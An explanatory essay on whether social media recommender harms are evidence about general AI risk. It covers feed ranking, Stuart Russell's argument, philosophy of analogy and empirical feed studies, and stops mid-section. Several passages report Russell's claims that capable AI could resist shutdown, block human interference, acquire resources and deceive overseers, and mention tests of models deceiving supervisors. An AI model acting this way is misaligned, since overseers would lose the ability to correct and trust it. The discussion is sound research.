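# When harms from recommender systems count as evidence about risks from general AI

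## What do recommender systems do, and how does the argument from them to general AI run?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos, songs or products for each user, usually by predicting how that user will react. Recommender systems assemble the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, and choose the suggestions beside a YouTube video. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and social media companies adopted them in earnest during the 2010s, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). People have since blamed them for addiction, political polarization and other harms, though researchers dispute how much of the blame is fair.

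Since about 2019, some AI researchers have also drawn a lesson from recommender systems about AI in general. They argue that if fairly simple software did great damage because companies gave it the wrong goal, far more capable software with a wrong goal could be disastrous. The best-known version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook.

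### From a thousand posts to a ranked feed

Platforms hold far more material than anyone can look at. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking posts, its users were missing 70 percent of their feeds.

The first step is to gather candidates and discard most of them. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, describe how Facebook, their employer, does this. Each user has more than a thousand posts waiting, mostly those that friends, groups and followed pages have shared since the last login. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, which leaves enough computing power to run larger neural networks on the rest. X (2026), formerly Twitter, also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which a similarity search retrieves from across the site, according to the documentation for its ranking code.

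Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in several ways. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities per post, including how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost it, linger over it, mute its author, or report it. Measured behavior of this sort (clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares) is usually called engagement.

The estimates come mostly from past behavior. Narayanan summarizes the method as asking how users like this one have responded to posts like this one. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the estimates are poor for any one person and any one post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok, the outlier, with a little over 5%. The estimates are much better across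 a whole population, which is why companies keep using them.

The last job is to turn several probabilities into one number, since a list can have only one order. One post may be likelier to get a like and another likelier to get a comment. Platforms settle the matter with a weighted sum:

score = Σ w_k · P(reaction k)

Here P(reaction k) is the model's estimate of the probability that the user will react in way k, and w_k is the weight the company gives that reaction. The sum runs over every reaction the model predicts. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower. The software sorts the posts by score and then makes some adjustments, many of them for variety. For instance, X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, and Facebook tries not to show several videos in a row.

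An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose that only likes and comments count, and that the model has made these predictions for one user:

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with a weight of 15 on comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49 |

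With equal weights, A ranks first by 0.11 to 0.07. With the heavier weight on comments, B ranks first by 0.49 to 0.25. The order flips as soon as a comment counts for more than three likes. The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weight, which a person chose, is different.

Real weights can be more lopsided than this. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from company documents that when Facebook overhauled its feed in 2018, its internal point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and thirty for a significant comment. With a weight of thirty, post B would beat post A by 0.94 to 0.40. Outsiders rarely see such figures. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter became the first major platform to publish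 its formula with the weights in 2023. It had to release the weights separately because it adjusted them so often that it stored them outside the code. X released newer code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, but the documentation gives the formula without the weights.

### Proxies, misalignment and agency

People at these companies care about advertising revenue, about whether users are content and come back, and perhaps about some civic goals. Narayanan explains that nobody has a good way to measure how showing a particular post to a particular person will affect any of those things months later. Engagement, such as a comment, can be measured for every post within seconds, so engineers use it as a stand-in. Hardly anyone at these companies cares about a comment for its own sake. Engagement is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable quantity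 that engineers train a system to increase in place of what they or the users care about.

For example, Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favor posts that spark "conversations and meaningful interactions." But software cannot observe whether an interaction is meaningful, so it counts comments, reactions and shares, even though a comment may be a kind word or an insult. Lada and colleagues describe how Facebook has tried to narrow the gap between these counts and what users value by asking them in surveys which posts were worth their time. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) treats the choice of weights as a statistical problem, in which how much a reaction should count depends on how faithfully it tracks what users value and how noisy the model's predictions of it are.

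The difference between a proxy and its target can be easy to see. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and the site filled up with misleading or sexualized thumbnails. The company then switched to ranking by expected watch time, which is also a proxy.

A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers want, for reasons other than lack of ability. A feed that keeps offering hockey to someone who hates sport doesn't qualify, because it is just bad at choosing what to recommend. The YouTube of 2011 is a better candidate, because its software was good at finding videos that people would click, but the company turned out to want something other than clicks. Because the definition depends on what the designers want, a system that pursues clicks is aligned if the company wants only clicks, whatever its users think of it.

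Agency is the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps by making and revising plans. Russell uses "agent" much more loosely. In a 2022 World Economic Forum interview, *What is AI?*, he counts a thermostat as an agent because it senses the temperature and switches the heater on or off. A thermostat has no agency in the stricter sense. A program that scores 500 posts by the user's predicted next reaction and sorts them has very little. A chess program that gives up its queen to force checkmate six moves later comes closer.

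A feed ranker is also a narrow system: it does one kind of task in one setting, and cannot write an email or book a flight. General AI is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and their more capable successors. Russell defines general-purpose AI more strictly, as AI that would match or exceed people at any intellectual task they can do, and his warnings are mainly about machines of that kind.

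### Russell's argument

Russell's argument about social media starts from a general criticism of how engineers build AI. In what he calls the "standard model," people give a machine a written objective, and the machine finds a way to achieve it. This goes wrong when the objective leaves something out. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In an example he gave to the World Economic Forum, a machine told to fix ocean acidification might find a reaction that works extremely well but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

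Russell's ocean machine is imaginary, but he gives recommender systems as an example of the same thing having already happened. The passage that made the comparison famous is in *Human Compatible* (2019), and *Algorithms That Change Us*, a blog post from Philosophies of Life, reprints most of it. Russell grants that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent," but says they matter because they reach billions of people. He thinks the real solution for software that seeks clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they already like, as one would expect. The argument's premises are as follows.

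1. Companies build the algorithm to maximize clicks. More exactly, its objective is click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents.
2. Making users more predictable raises clicks. If the software can tell what someone will click on, it can supply more of it. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable than others, so moving users toward the extremes is one way to get there.
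3. The algorithm learned to do this. No engineer had to intend it. On Russell's account the software learns to modify its environment so as to increase its reward, and here the environment is the user's mind.
4. The social damage was large. Russell's list includes the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he allows that some humans lent a hand.
5. A more capable system with a fixed objective would do worse. In the book this comes as an invitation to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

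A recommender system can sometimes get more clicks by changing what users like than by catering to what they already like. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user with broad tastes clicks on three posts a day, or 90 over thirty days. If the software instead spends the first ten days showing material the user likes a little less, it gets only two clicks a day. But if that material draws the user into a subject on which they click six times a day for the remaining twenty days, the total is 20 + 120 = 140. Software that maximizes only the next click would never do this, because it reduces clicks for the first ten days. Software that maximizes total clicks over the month would, provided it could discover that the strategy works. Whether any real feed has done this is contested.

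Russell's confidence in the third premise varies. In the 2022 interview, he told the World Economic Forum that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built." In his written testimony of 2023, he at one point attributes the claim to "theoretical analysis and simulations" and complains that secretive companies make large experiments impossible, but some pages later he repeats the claim without the qualification. He also omits it from his spoken statement at the same hearing, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023), where he makes the whole case in one sentence, saying that social media algorithms were supposed to maximize clicks and learned to do it by manipulating users and polarizing societies.

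The first four premises concern what certain software did in the 2010s, while the fifth concerns machines that nobody had built when Russell wrote. The step from those four to the fifth depends on a shared diagnosis that in both cases people give a machine a fixed objective that omits something they care about. Slate Star Codex's 2020 *Book Review* describes the same step in the book as a whole. Russell traces current controversies over Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars to systems that do what people told them to do instead of what people wanted, and then argues that superintelligent systems will have the same problem.

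Russell also argues that greater capability would give a badly directed system new ways to pursue its objective. In his testimony, he calls recommender systems "very simple algorithms" and says that more intelligent systems could prevent human interference, acquire more resources and, if necessary, deceive people about their intentions. The first four premises don't describe a feed doing any of these things.

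### Three conclusions that people draw

People take different things away from this argument, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest conclusion is that objectives are easy to misspecify. Russell illustrates this by trying to repair the instruction about the oceans. If we add that the machine must spare the oxygen, it might poison the fish, and if we add the fish, it might still harm the seaweed or something else we didn't mention. The only evidence this conclusion needs from recommender systems is an example of a proxy diverging from what people wanted, such as YouTube's thumbnails. A reader could accept it and still doubt that any algorithm ever changed anyone's politics.

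Another conclusion is that such faults are hard to correct once a system is in use, which can mean that a company will not fix its product or that a machine will not let anyone fix it. For social media, Russell's reasons concern people and institutions. Very large corporations protect the algorithms and keep the relevant data to themselves. And if a feed really has changed its users' preferences, those users will not complain, since they now believe their new views are right. He told the World Economic Forum that this makes social media "probably the hardest problem," because moral philosophy has no settled answer on whether to serve the person as they were or as they have become. For general AI, his reason concerns the machine itself. A system that is certain of its objective has reason to resist being switched off, because it can achieve nothing while off. He therefore proposes building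 machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so ask before acting and accept being switched off.

The most alarming conclusion is that the result could be catastrophic. In the executive summary of his testimony, Russell writes that the risks of human-level AI that nobody knows how to control extend to human extinction. This conclusion depends most on the fifth premise. Even on Russell's account of the damage, recommender systems did not come near to ending civilization, so the case for catastrophe has to rest on what a more capable system would add. Someone could accept that objectives are easy to get wrong and that companies are slow to fix them, and still expect the harm from general AI to be serious but survivable.

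Russell thinks some advanced systems differ from recommenders, which have an objective that somebody wrote down. Developers first train large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to imitate human writing, and he suspects that the models pick up human goals in the process, such as persuading a reader or becoming rich. He told the senators that this is worse than the situation with social media, because "we don't even know what their objectives are."

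## What makes a harm from one kind of system evidence about another kind?

Russell argues from what feeds did to what general AI might do. People often make this kind of inference, for instance when they judge whether a chemical is dangerous to humans by what it does to rats. It can work very well or fail badly, and philosophers of science have put a lot of effort into working out when it is reliable.

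### How far a harm should move us

A harm supports a hypothesis only if the harm was more to be expected with the hypothesis true than with it false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more:

likelihood ratio = P(harm, if the hypothesis is true) / P(harm, if the hypothesis is false)

At a ratio of 1, we learn nothing about the hypothesis from the harm, however bad the harm was.

Suppose that, before hearing about recommender systems, someone gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that a highly capable AI with a badly chosen objective would cause a catastrophe. (The numbers in this example are invented.) They think that if the hypothesis is true, recommender systems were 90% likely to do serious social harm, because the same fault would already show up in simpler software. If it is false, they still put the chance at 60%, since companies that sell attention can do plenty of harm for other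 reasons. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14.3%. The increase is small, although the harm seemed to fit the hypothesis so well, because the harm was 60% likely even if the hypothesis was false. If that figure had been 10%, the ratio would have been 9 and the new probability 50%. So besides showing that feeds did harm, we have to ask how likely the harm would have been if the hypothesis were false.

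Now suppose that later studies leave this person only 80% sure that the harm happened. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. The person works out the answer assuming the harm happened and again assuming it didn't, then averages the two with weights of 80% and 20%.

1. If the harm occurred, the probability of the hypothesis is 14.3%, as before.
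2. If it did not occur, the ratio comes from the chances of no harm, which are 10% with the hypothesis true and 40% with it false. That makes 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The odds fall from 1 to 9 to 0.25 to 9, or 1 to 36, which is 2.7%.
3. The average is 0.8 × 14.3% + 0.2 × 2.7%, or about 12.0%.

A modest doubt about the harm has removed more than half of the gain. Before looking at any evidence, this person expected the harm with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63%. If the studies leave them exactly 63% sure of the harm, their confidence in the hypothesis returns to its original 10%, and if the studies leave them less sure, that confidence should fall below 10%.

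Jeffrey's rule applies when the studies matter only because they change how sure we are that the harm occurred. A study that confirms the harm but traces it to a manager's decision also changes how likely the harm would have been if the hypothesis were false, so we need a new likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the hypothesis. For YouTube's thumbnails, it is high for the hypothesis that objectives are easy to misspecify, and close to 1 for the hypothesis that machines could one day end civilization.

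Nobody can look up the 90% or the 60%. A person who puts them far apart must think that some connection between feeds and general AI makes the two tend to turn out alike. Comparing them can't establish that connection by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains that an analogy usually consists of facts we had already taken into account, so pointing it out gives us nothing new to update on. One solution, which the entry credits to the philosopher Wesley Salmon among others, is to use analogy only to show that a hypothesis is plausible enough to start with a non-negligible probability. Any later change in that probability has to come from new evidence.

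### Which similarities count

*Analogy bank for AI safety* illustrates the usual form of the argument with cigarettes. AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI too. The argument works only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough in the relevant ways, and the difficulty is in deciding which ways are relevant.

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse analyzed arguments from analogy by listing the features that two things share, the features on which they differ, and the features of the first that the second may or may not have. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might support life. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have moons, and Earth has life, so perhaps Mars does too. Recommender systems and general AI are both trained on proxy objectives, but only recommender systems are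 limited to one kind of task. Whether general AI shares their tendency to do large-scale harm is unknown.

Hesse thought that an argument by analogy needs a causal link, in the known case, between the shared features and the outcome. She also ruled out any analogy where the new case lacks something essential to how the known case works. For example, scientists once made a lot of progress by treating heat as a fluid, but heat turned out not to be conserved as a fluid is.

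These conditions are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its sulfurous smell. He guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it attracts electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no cause that linked the twelve features to this one. He knew the list didn't settle the question and ended it with "Let the experiment be made," but his guess was right.

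The philosopher Paul Bartha offers a looser version of Hesse's idea. He requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the outcome, though it need not be causal. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

More similarities do not always make the evidence stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars today is also frozen, but that similarity weakens the case because cold makes life harder. The case is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer and so less like Antarctica. Likewise, feeds and chatbots both run on neural networks, but this matters only if neural networks had something to do with the harm.

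In the 1980s, long before he wrote about social media, Russell showed with Todd Davies that the conclusion of an analogy is certain if we know everything that determines the outcome and the two cases match on all of it. If a used car's value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history, then two cars that match on all six must have the same value. The argument from feeds to general AI falls well short of this standard, because the damage from a bad objective surely depends on how capable the system is, and general AI would differ from feeds in capability. But hardly any useful analogy would meet the standard, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes to the whole approach. Researchers test drugs on animals, for example, without knowing everything that determines their effects.

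Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad ones. Physicists once inferred that light must travel through a medium because sound and water waves do, and no rule of logic would have shown them their mistake. Norton thinks that a good analogy always depends on a particular fact that covers both cases, and that we can check the analogy by checking that fact. Engineers do this with the Reynolds analogy, which treats a moving fluid's loss of heat as proportional to its loss of momentum through friction. They measured both losses and found that the analogy works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

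For recommender systems, the relevant fact might be that software which gets very good at raising a proxy does so at the expense of whatever the proxy leaves out. If this is true of learning systems in general, feeds are a fair sample of them, but if it is true only where a company earns money from the proxy, the harms are mostly evidence about companies.

### Comparing mechanisms

The philosopher Daniel Steel has given the most practical advice on how to check whether a finding about one kind of system applies to another. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, whose main example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons from mold. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but, in the experiments Steel discusses, not in mice. Researchers can't ethically feed people poison to find out whether humans are more like rats or mice. Observing people who had eaten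 aflatoxins by accident didn't settle the question, because many had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer.

We seem to need the answer before we can use the evidence. To know that rats are a good guide to how a poison affects people, we have to know that it works the same way in both. But if we knew how it works in people, we wouldn't need to test it on rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. *Models and mechanisms* adds that a good method must work even when the animal and the human differ in ways that affect the outcome, as they nearly always do.

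Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism. Researchers first work out the chain of steps from the poison to the cancer in the animal. Then they study people only at the steps where the species are most likely to differ, preferably at a late step that any effect has to pass through. If that late step looks the same in both species, differences earlier in the chain cannot have blocked the effect.

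The first stage of processing aflatoxins in the body is much the same in mice, rats and people. In the second stage, mice neutralize the poison very effectively, while rats and people don't. Researchers also found that the poison produces the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Rats are therefore better evidence about the danger to people than mice are. Results from rats may even understate that danger, since the poison left fewer traces on rat DNA than on human DNA, though Trott points out that a fair comparison would use rat cells in a dish as well.

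We can draw a similar chain for a badly chosen objective. A company picks a proxy, and training makes the software good at raising it. The software finds a way of raising it that hurts people. People may or may not notice the harm, and may or may not correct the software. Feeds and general AI look most alike at the start of this chain. They are most likely to differ near the end, because a system with agency might hide what it is doing or resist correction, and a feed that ranks posts cannot. By Steel's standard, we should compare those late steps, and similarities in how companies choose their metrics can't make up for not knowing what happens there. General AI might have some protection that feeds lacked, like the mouse compared with the rat, or it might be worse off, like the human.

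In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) thinks aflatoxins were an unusually easy case for Steel's method. People had already eaten the poison and developed cancer, and the only question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. It is much harder to predict an effect that has never occurred. Suppose free bed nets have cut malaria in one country, and a charity wants to know whether they would do so in another. The answer depends partly on whether people there would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing, and there can be no statistics on that where nobody has been given a net.

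Predictions of an AI catastrophe are of this harder sort. But Khosrowi doesn't think such cases are hopeless, because one can sometimes test part of the mechanism separately. The charity could try its insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask people what they would do with a net. AI researchers can similarly test, for example, whether today's frontier models will deceive their supervisors when deception helps them reach a goal. That would show whether one step of the chain can happen, but not what a more capable successor would do outside the laboratory.

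### Cases chosen because they went wrong

John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will share the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would require a random sample of properties, whereas advocates of an analogy select the similarities and critics select the differences. Recommender systems were not chosen at random for comparison with general AI either.

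People cite recommender systems because they seem to have gone wrong. Other systems also use proxies for what people want. A spam filter learns to match the labels that people have put on old email, though people want an inbox without junk. A route planner looks for the shortest predicted drive, though people want a good journey. Both have faults, but nobody cites them as early signs of disaster.

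A harm is weaker evidence about other kinds of system if we found it by searching many kinds for one that did harm. Suppose there are fifty kinds of software, each with a proxy objective. On a pessimistic view of proxies, each kind has a 20% chance of doing serious harm, and on an optimistic view only 5%. If we name one kind in advance and it then does harm, the likelihood ratio in favor of pessimism is 20 / 5 = 4, which raises a 10% prior to 31%. If we instead search all fifty for one that did harm, we are practically certain to find one on the pessimistic view. On the optimistic view the chance is still 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, if the fifty cases are independent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.08, which raises the 10% prior only to 10.7%.

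Selection bias is probably a less serious problem for recommender systems. They reach billions of people, so someone who wanted to study the most influential learning software of the 2010s would have chosen them without knowing whether they caused harm. Other systems may also do harm that nobody has looked for. And one bad case is enough to show that a harm can happen, however we found it. To claim that it usually happens, we would also have to count the systems that seem harmless, such as spam filters.

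### When better evidence makes the comparison redundant

Once doctors know what a poison does to people, they can stop arguing about rats. Philosophers call this screening off. Direct evidence screens off an indirect clue if, given the direct evidence, the clue no longer changes the probability of the hypothesis:

P(hypothesis, given the direct evidence and the clue) = P(hypothesis, given the direct evidence)

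Khosrowi similarly argues that a policy trial run elsewhere is redundant if we can learn each step of the mechanism in the place we care about. More generally, how much we learn from one clue can depend on what the other clues showed. *Process Tracing Applications* demonstrates this with causal models of democratization and economic growth.

Suppose the record of feeds matters only as evidence about whether training on a proxy gives general models the wrong goals. If researchers could directly read a model's goals, the record would add no further evidence about that model. Existing tests are not that good, but even an imperfect test can leave little for the record to add. Say someone starts at 50% and the record has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which on its own would raise the probability to 60%. If a direct test with a ratio of 99 has already raised it to 99%, the record raises it only to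 99.3%. The test does not strictly screen off the record, which still has a ratio of 1.5, but the practical effect is nearly the same.

Direct evidence makes indirect evidence redundant only for the questions that the direct evidence answers. A laboratory test of a model is little help in predicting what a company will do when a profitable product turns out to be harmful. The history of social media may be some of the best evidence available on that question. A test of this year's model is also only indirect evidence about its successors, although the comparison is much closer than one with a recommender feed.

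### The dispute over analogies in AI risk

In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that most analogies used by people who worry about AI do more harm than good. He collected ten, including comparisons to aliens, engineered viruses, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. One was Russell's remark that building AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Barnett objected that such analogies give listeners a vivid picture of how AI will behave without giving them a reason to believe it.

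Barnett also thought that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul you as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee analogy shows it is logically possible for a well-raised AI to turn out badly, but denied that it shows this is likely.

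Recommender systems were not among his ten examples, but they are a better comparison than most of those because they are real software with a record that people can study. They are still open to the same charge of selective use. In an exchange that Barnett quotes, a podcast host mentions recommendation algorithms alongside Google Maps and phones as familiar tools that make it hard to see why AI would be dangerous at all. The same software can be cited as a warning or as reassurance, depending on who brings it up.

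Barnett allowed that one kind of comparison can count as evidence. Someone who gathers all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit their argument, can work out how often things go wrong. This corrects the selection problem, though people can keep arguing about which cases are relevant.

Several people replied that nobody can think about a new technology without analogies. One pointed out that Barnett's own picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and fill human-shaped roles, makes readers think of children. Another said that we should judge the point of a comparison rather than the thing chosen for it, since any two things differ in countless ways. A third suggested ranking analogies below reference classes and explicit models. This ranking seems about right and is close to what Barnett wanted.

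A later critic complained that whenever someone offers a reassuring precedent, people respond that future AI will be too different for it to apply. Anyone who gives that answer should be equally wary of alarming precedents, including recommender systems. They could reply that greater capability removes the safeguards and leaves the danger in place, but this claim about mechanisms needs its own evidence.

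Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, makes the best case for learning from simpler systems. He argued in 2022 that findings about AI often carry over surprisingly far, even when new abilities appear that nobody predicted. He illustrates this most clearly with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that fool a neural network. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Nine years later, after several major changes in the field, every neural network that Steinhardt knew of still had the weakness, and the main partial remedy was the same.

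Steinhardt found the same pattern in biology. In the middle of the twentieth century, some scientists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, which some colleagues thought were too simple to teach anyone much about higher organisms. The work led to many of the founding discoveries of molecular biology, and most of the essentials hold for humans, who have some 30 trillion cells. Steinhardt adds that finding the right generalization takes thought, and that the reason a finding carries over is often obvious only afterwards. One reader replied that the biologists already knew a good deal about humans, whereas an alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

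Barnett and Steinhardt disagree less than it first appears. Barnett objects to comparisons that lack a mechanism or a fair count of cases, while Steinhardt's best example is a weakness that researchers have found repeatedly in different kinds of networks. The argument from recommender systems falls somewhere between. Researchers can test many systems for whether proxies diverge from what people want. But the claim that a feed radicalized its users concerns a few platforms in one decade, and generalizing from it would be risky even if everyone agreed that it happened.

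Researchers can also test directly how well findings from one system apply to another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared small language models from the Pythia family. The models came in four sizes, with nine versions of each size that shared the same design and training data but had different random starting points. Trott looked for a simple component that attends to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). It appeared at about the same stage of training in nearly every model, after roughly two billion tokens, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Its position inside the network varied much more. So even among models this closely related, studying one would help predict roughly when the component would appear in another, but would be less help in predicting where.

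## What harm have recommender systems been shown to cause?

Russell's fourth premise, that the social damage was large, is hard to test because people never encounter a feed's ranking on its own. Someone who spends an evening on Facebook sees posts ordered by ranking software, mostly from friends and pages they chose, on a site that also has comments, notifications and other people's holiday photos. If they finish the evening angrier at the other political party, any of these might be the cause.

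Researchers can separate these influences by changing one thing at a time. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, tests the ranking, whereas paying people to leave the platform tests everything about it at once. Comparing what people watch with what the software would have steered them toward gives some idea of what they were looking for anyway. So people feeling better after quitting Facebook isn't yet evidence against its recommender system, although critics often cite it as such.

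Most of the effects below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts vary. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 SD to about the 69th.

### What ranking selects

The clearest results concern what appears in the feed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking software would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

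The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers said the ranked tweets left them feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD.

The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD when the tweets were political. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so engagement and stated preferences conflict, though mainly for political tweets. Users who see few political tweets might have little to complain about.

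In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user, ranking the same twenty or so tweets according to whether the user had said they wanted more like them. This feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what people say they want therefore does not eliminate partisanship, at least with so small a pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's software had picked.

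The audit covered only a short period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so years of ranking had already shaped its contents.

A later study of X compared feeds with users' personal values and found a similar gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, gave 715 users a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, including humility and hedonism. They scored the posts in each user's ranked and chronological feeds on the same values. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to get into the ranked feed than posts that matched them.

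The researchers' explanation is that people often reply to posts because they object to them. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reported that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the software seems to learn more from a reply than from a like. Someone who argues with a post is therefore shown more posts they object to. The researchers told Fast Company Middle East that the effect was stronger for Democrats, who objected more than Republicans to the posts they replied to.

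Users seem aware of the gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults readily distinguished the news that would draw the most engagement from the news they thought an ideal feed should put first.

### Does ranking change anyone's politics?

A feed can be full of angry posts without making its readers angrier in general. The largest test of whether feeds do make readers angrier took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. The researchers moved some participants to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the usual ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

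People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess teaches, reported that they saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no significant change in users' positions on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. Related experiments on Facebook that removed reshared posts, or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarization either.

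The dispute over this 2023 paper began when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that it did not take into account temporary emergency changes Facebook had made to its ranking after the election. These "break glass" measures were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the critics showed that they reduced the misinformation in users' feeds. One of the critics, Przemyslaw Grabowicz, told University College Dublin that the 2023 paper gave the impression that Facebook's normal algorithm is good at stopping misinformation, which he doubted.

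This objection most weakens the comparison of untrustworthy content, since Facebook's ranked feed may have performed well only because the company had temporarily reduced such content in it. It weakens the result on attitudes less, but for part of the study the comparison group was using a milder algorithm than usual, which would make any harm from the normal one harder to detect.

There are other reasons for caution. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out that the treatments ran from 24 September to 23 December, but participants answered the questions about their feelings about half-way through, so the new feed had less than three months to affect their answers. The collaboration also depended on Meta. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary on a newer paper from the same project, notes that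 twelve of that paper's thirty authors were current or former Meta employees and all the measurement ran through Meta's systems. However, the academics who led the work took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text.

An experiment on X suggests another reason why switching off a ranked feed might change so little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran it without the company's involvement and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly three quarters who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed didn't change their political views, just as on Facebook.

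People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right politically. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations.

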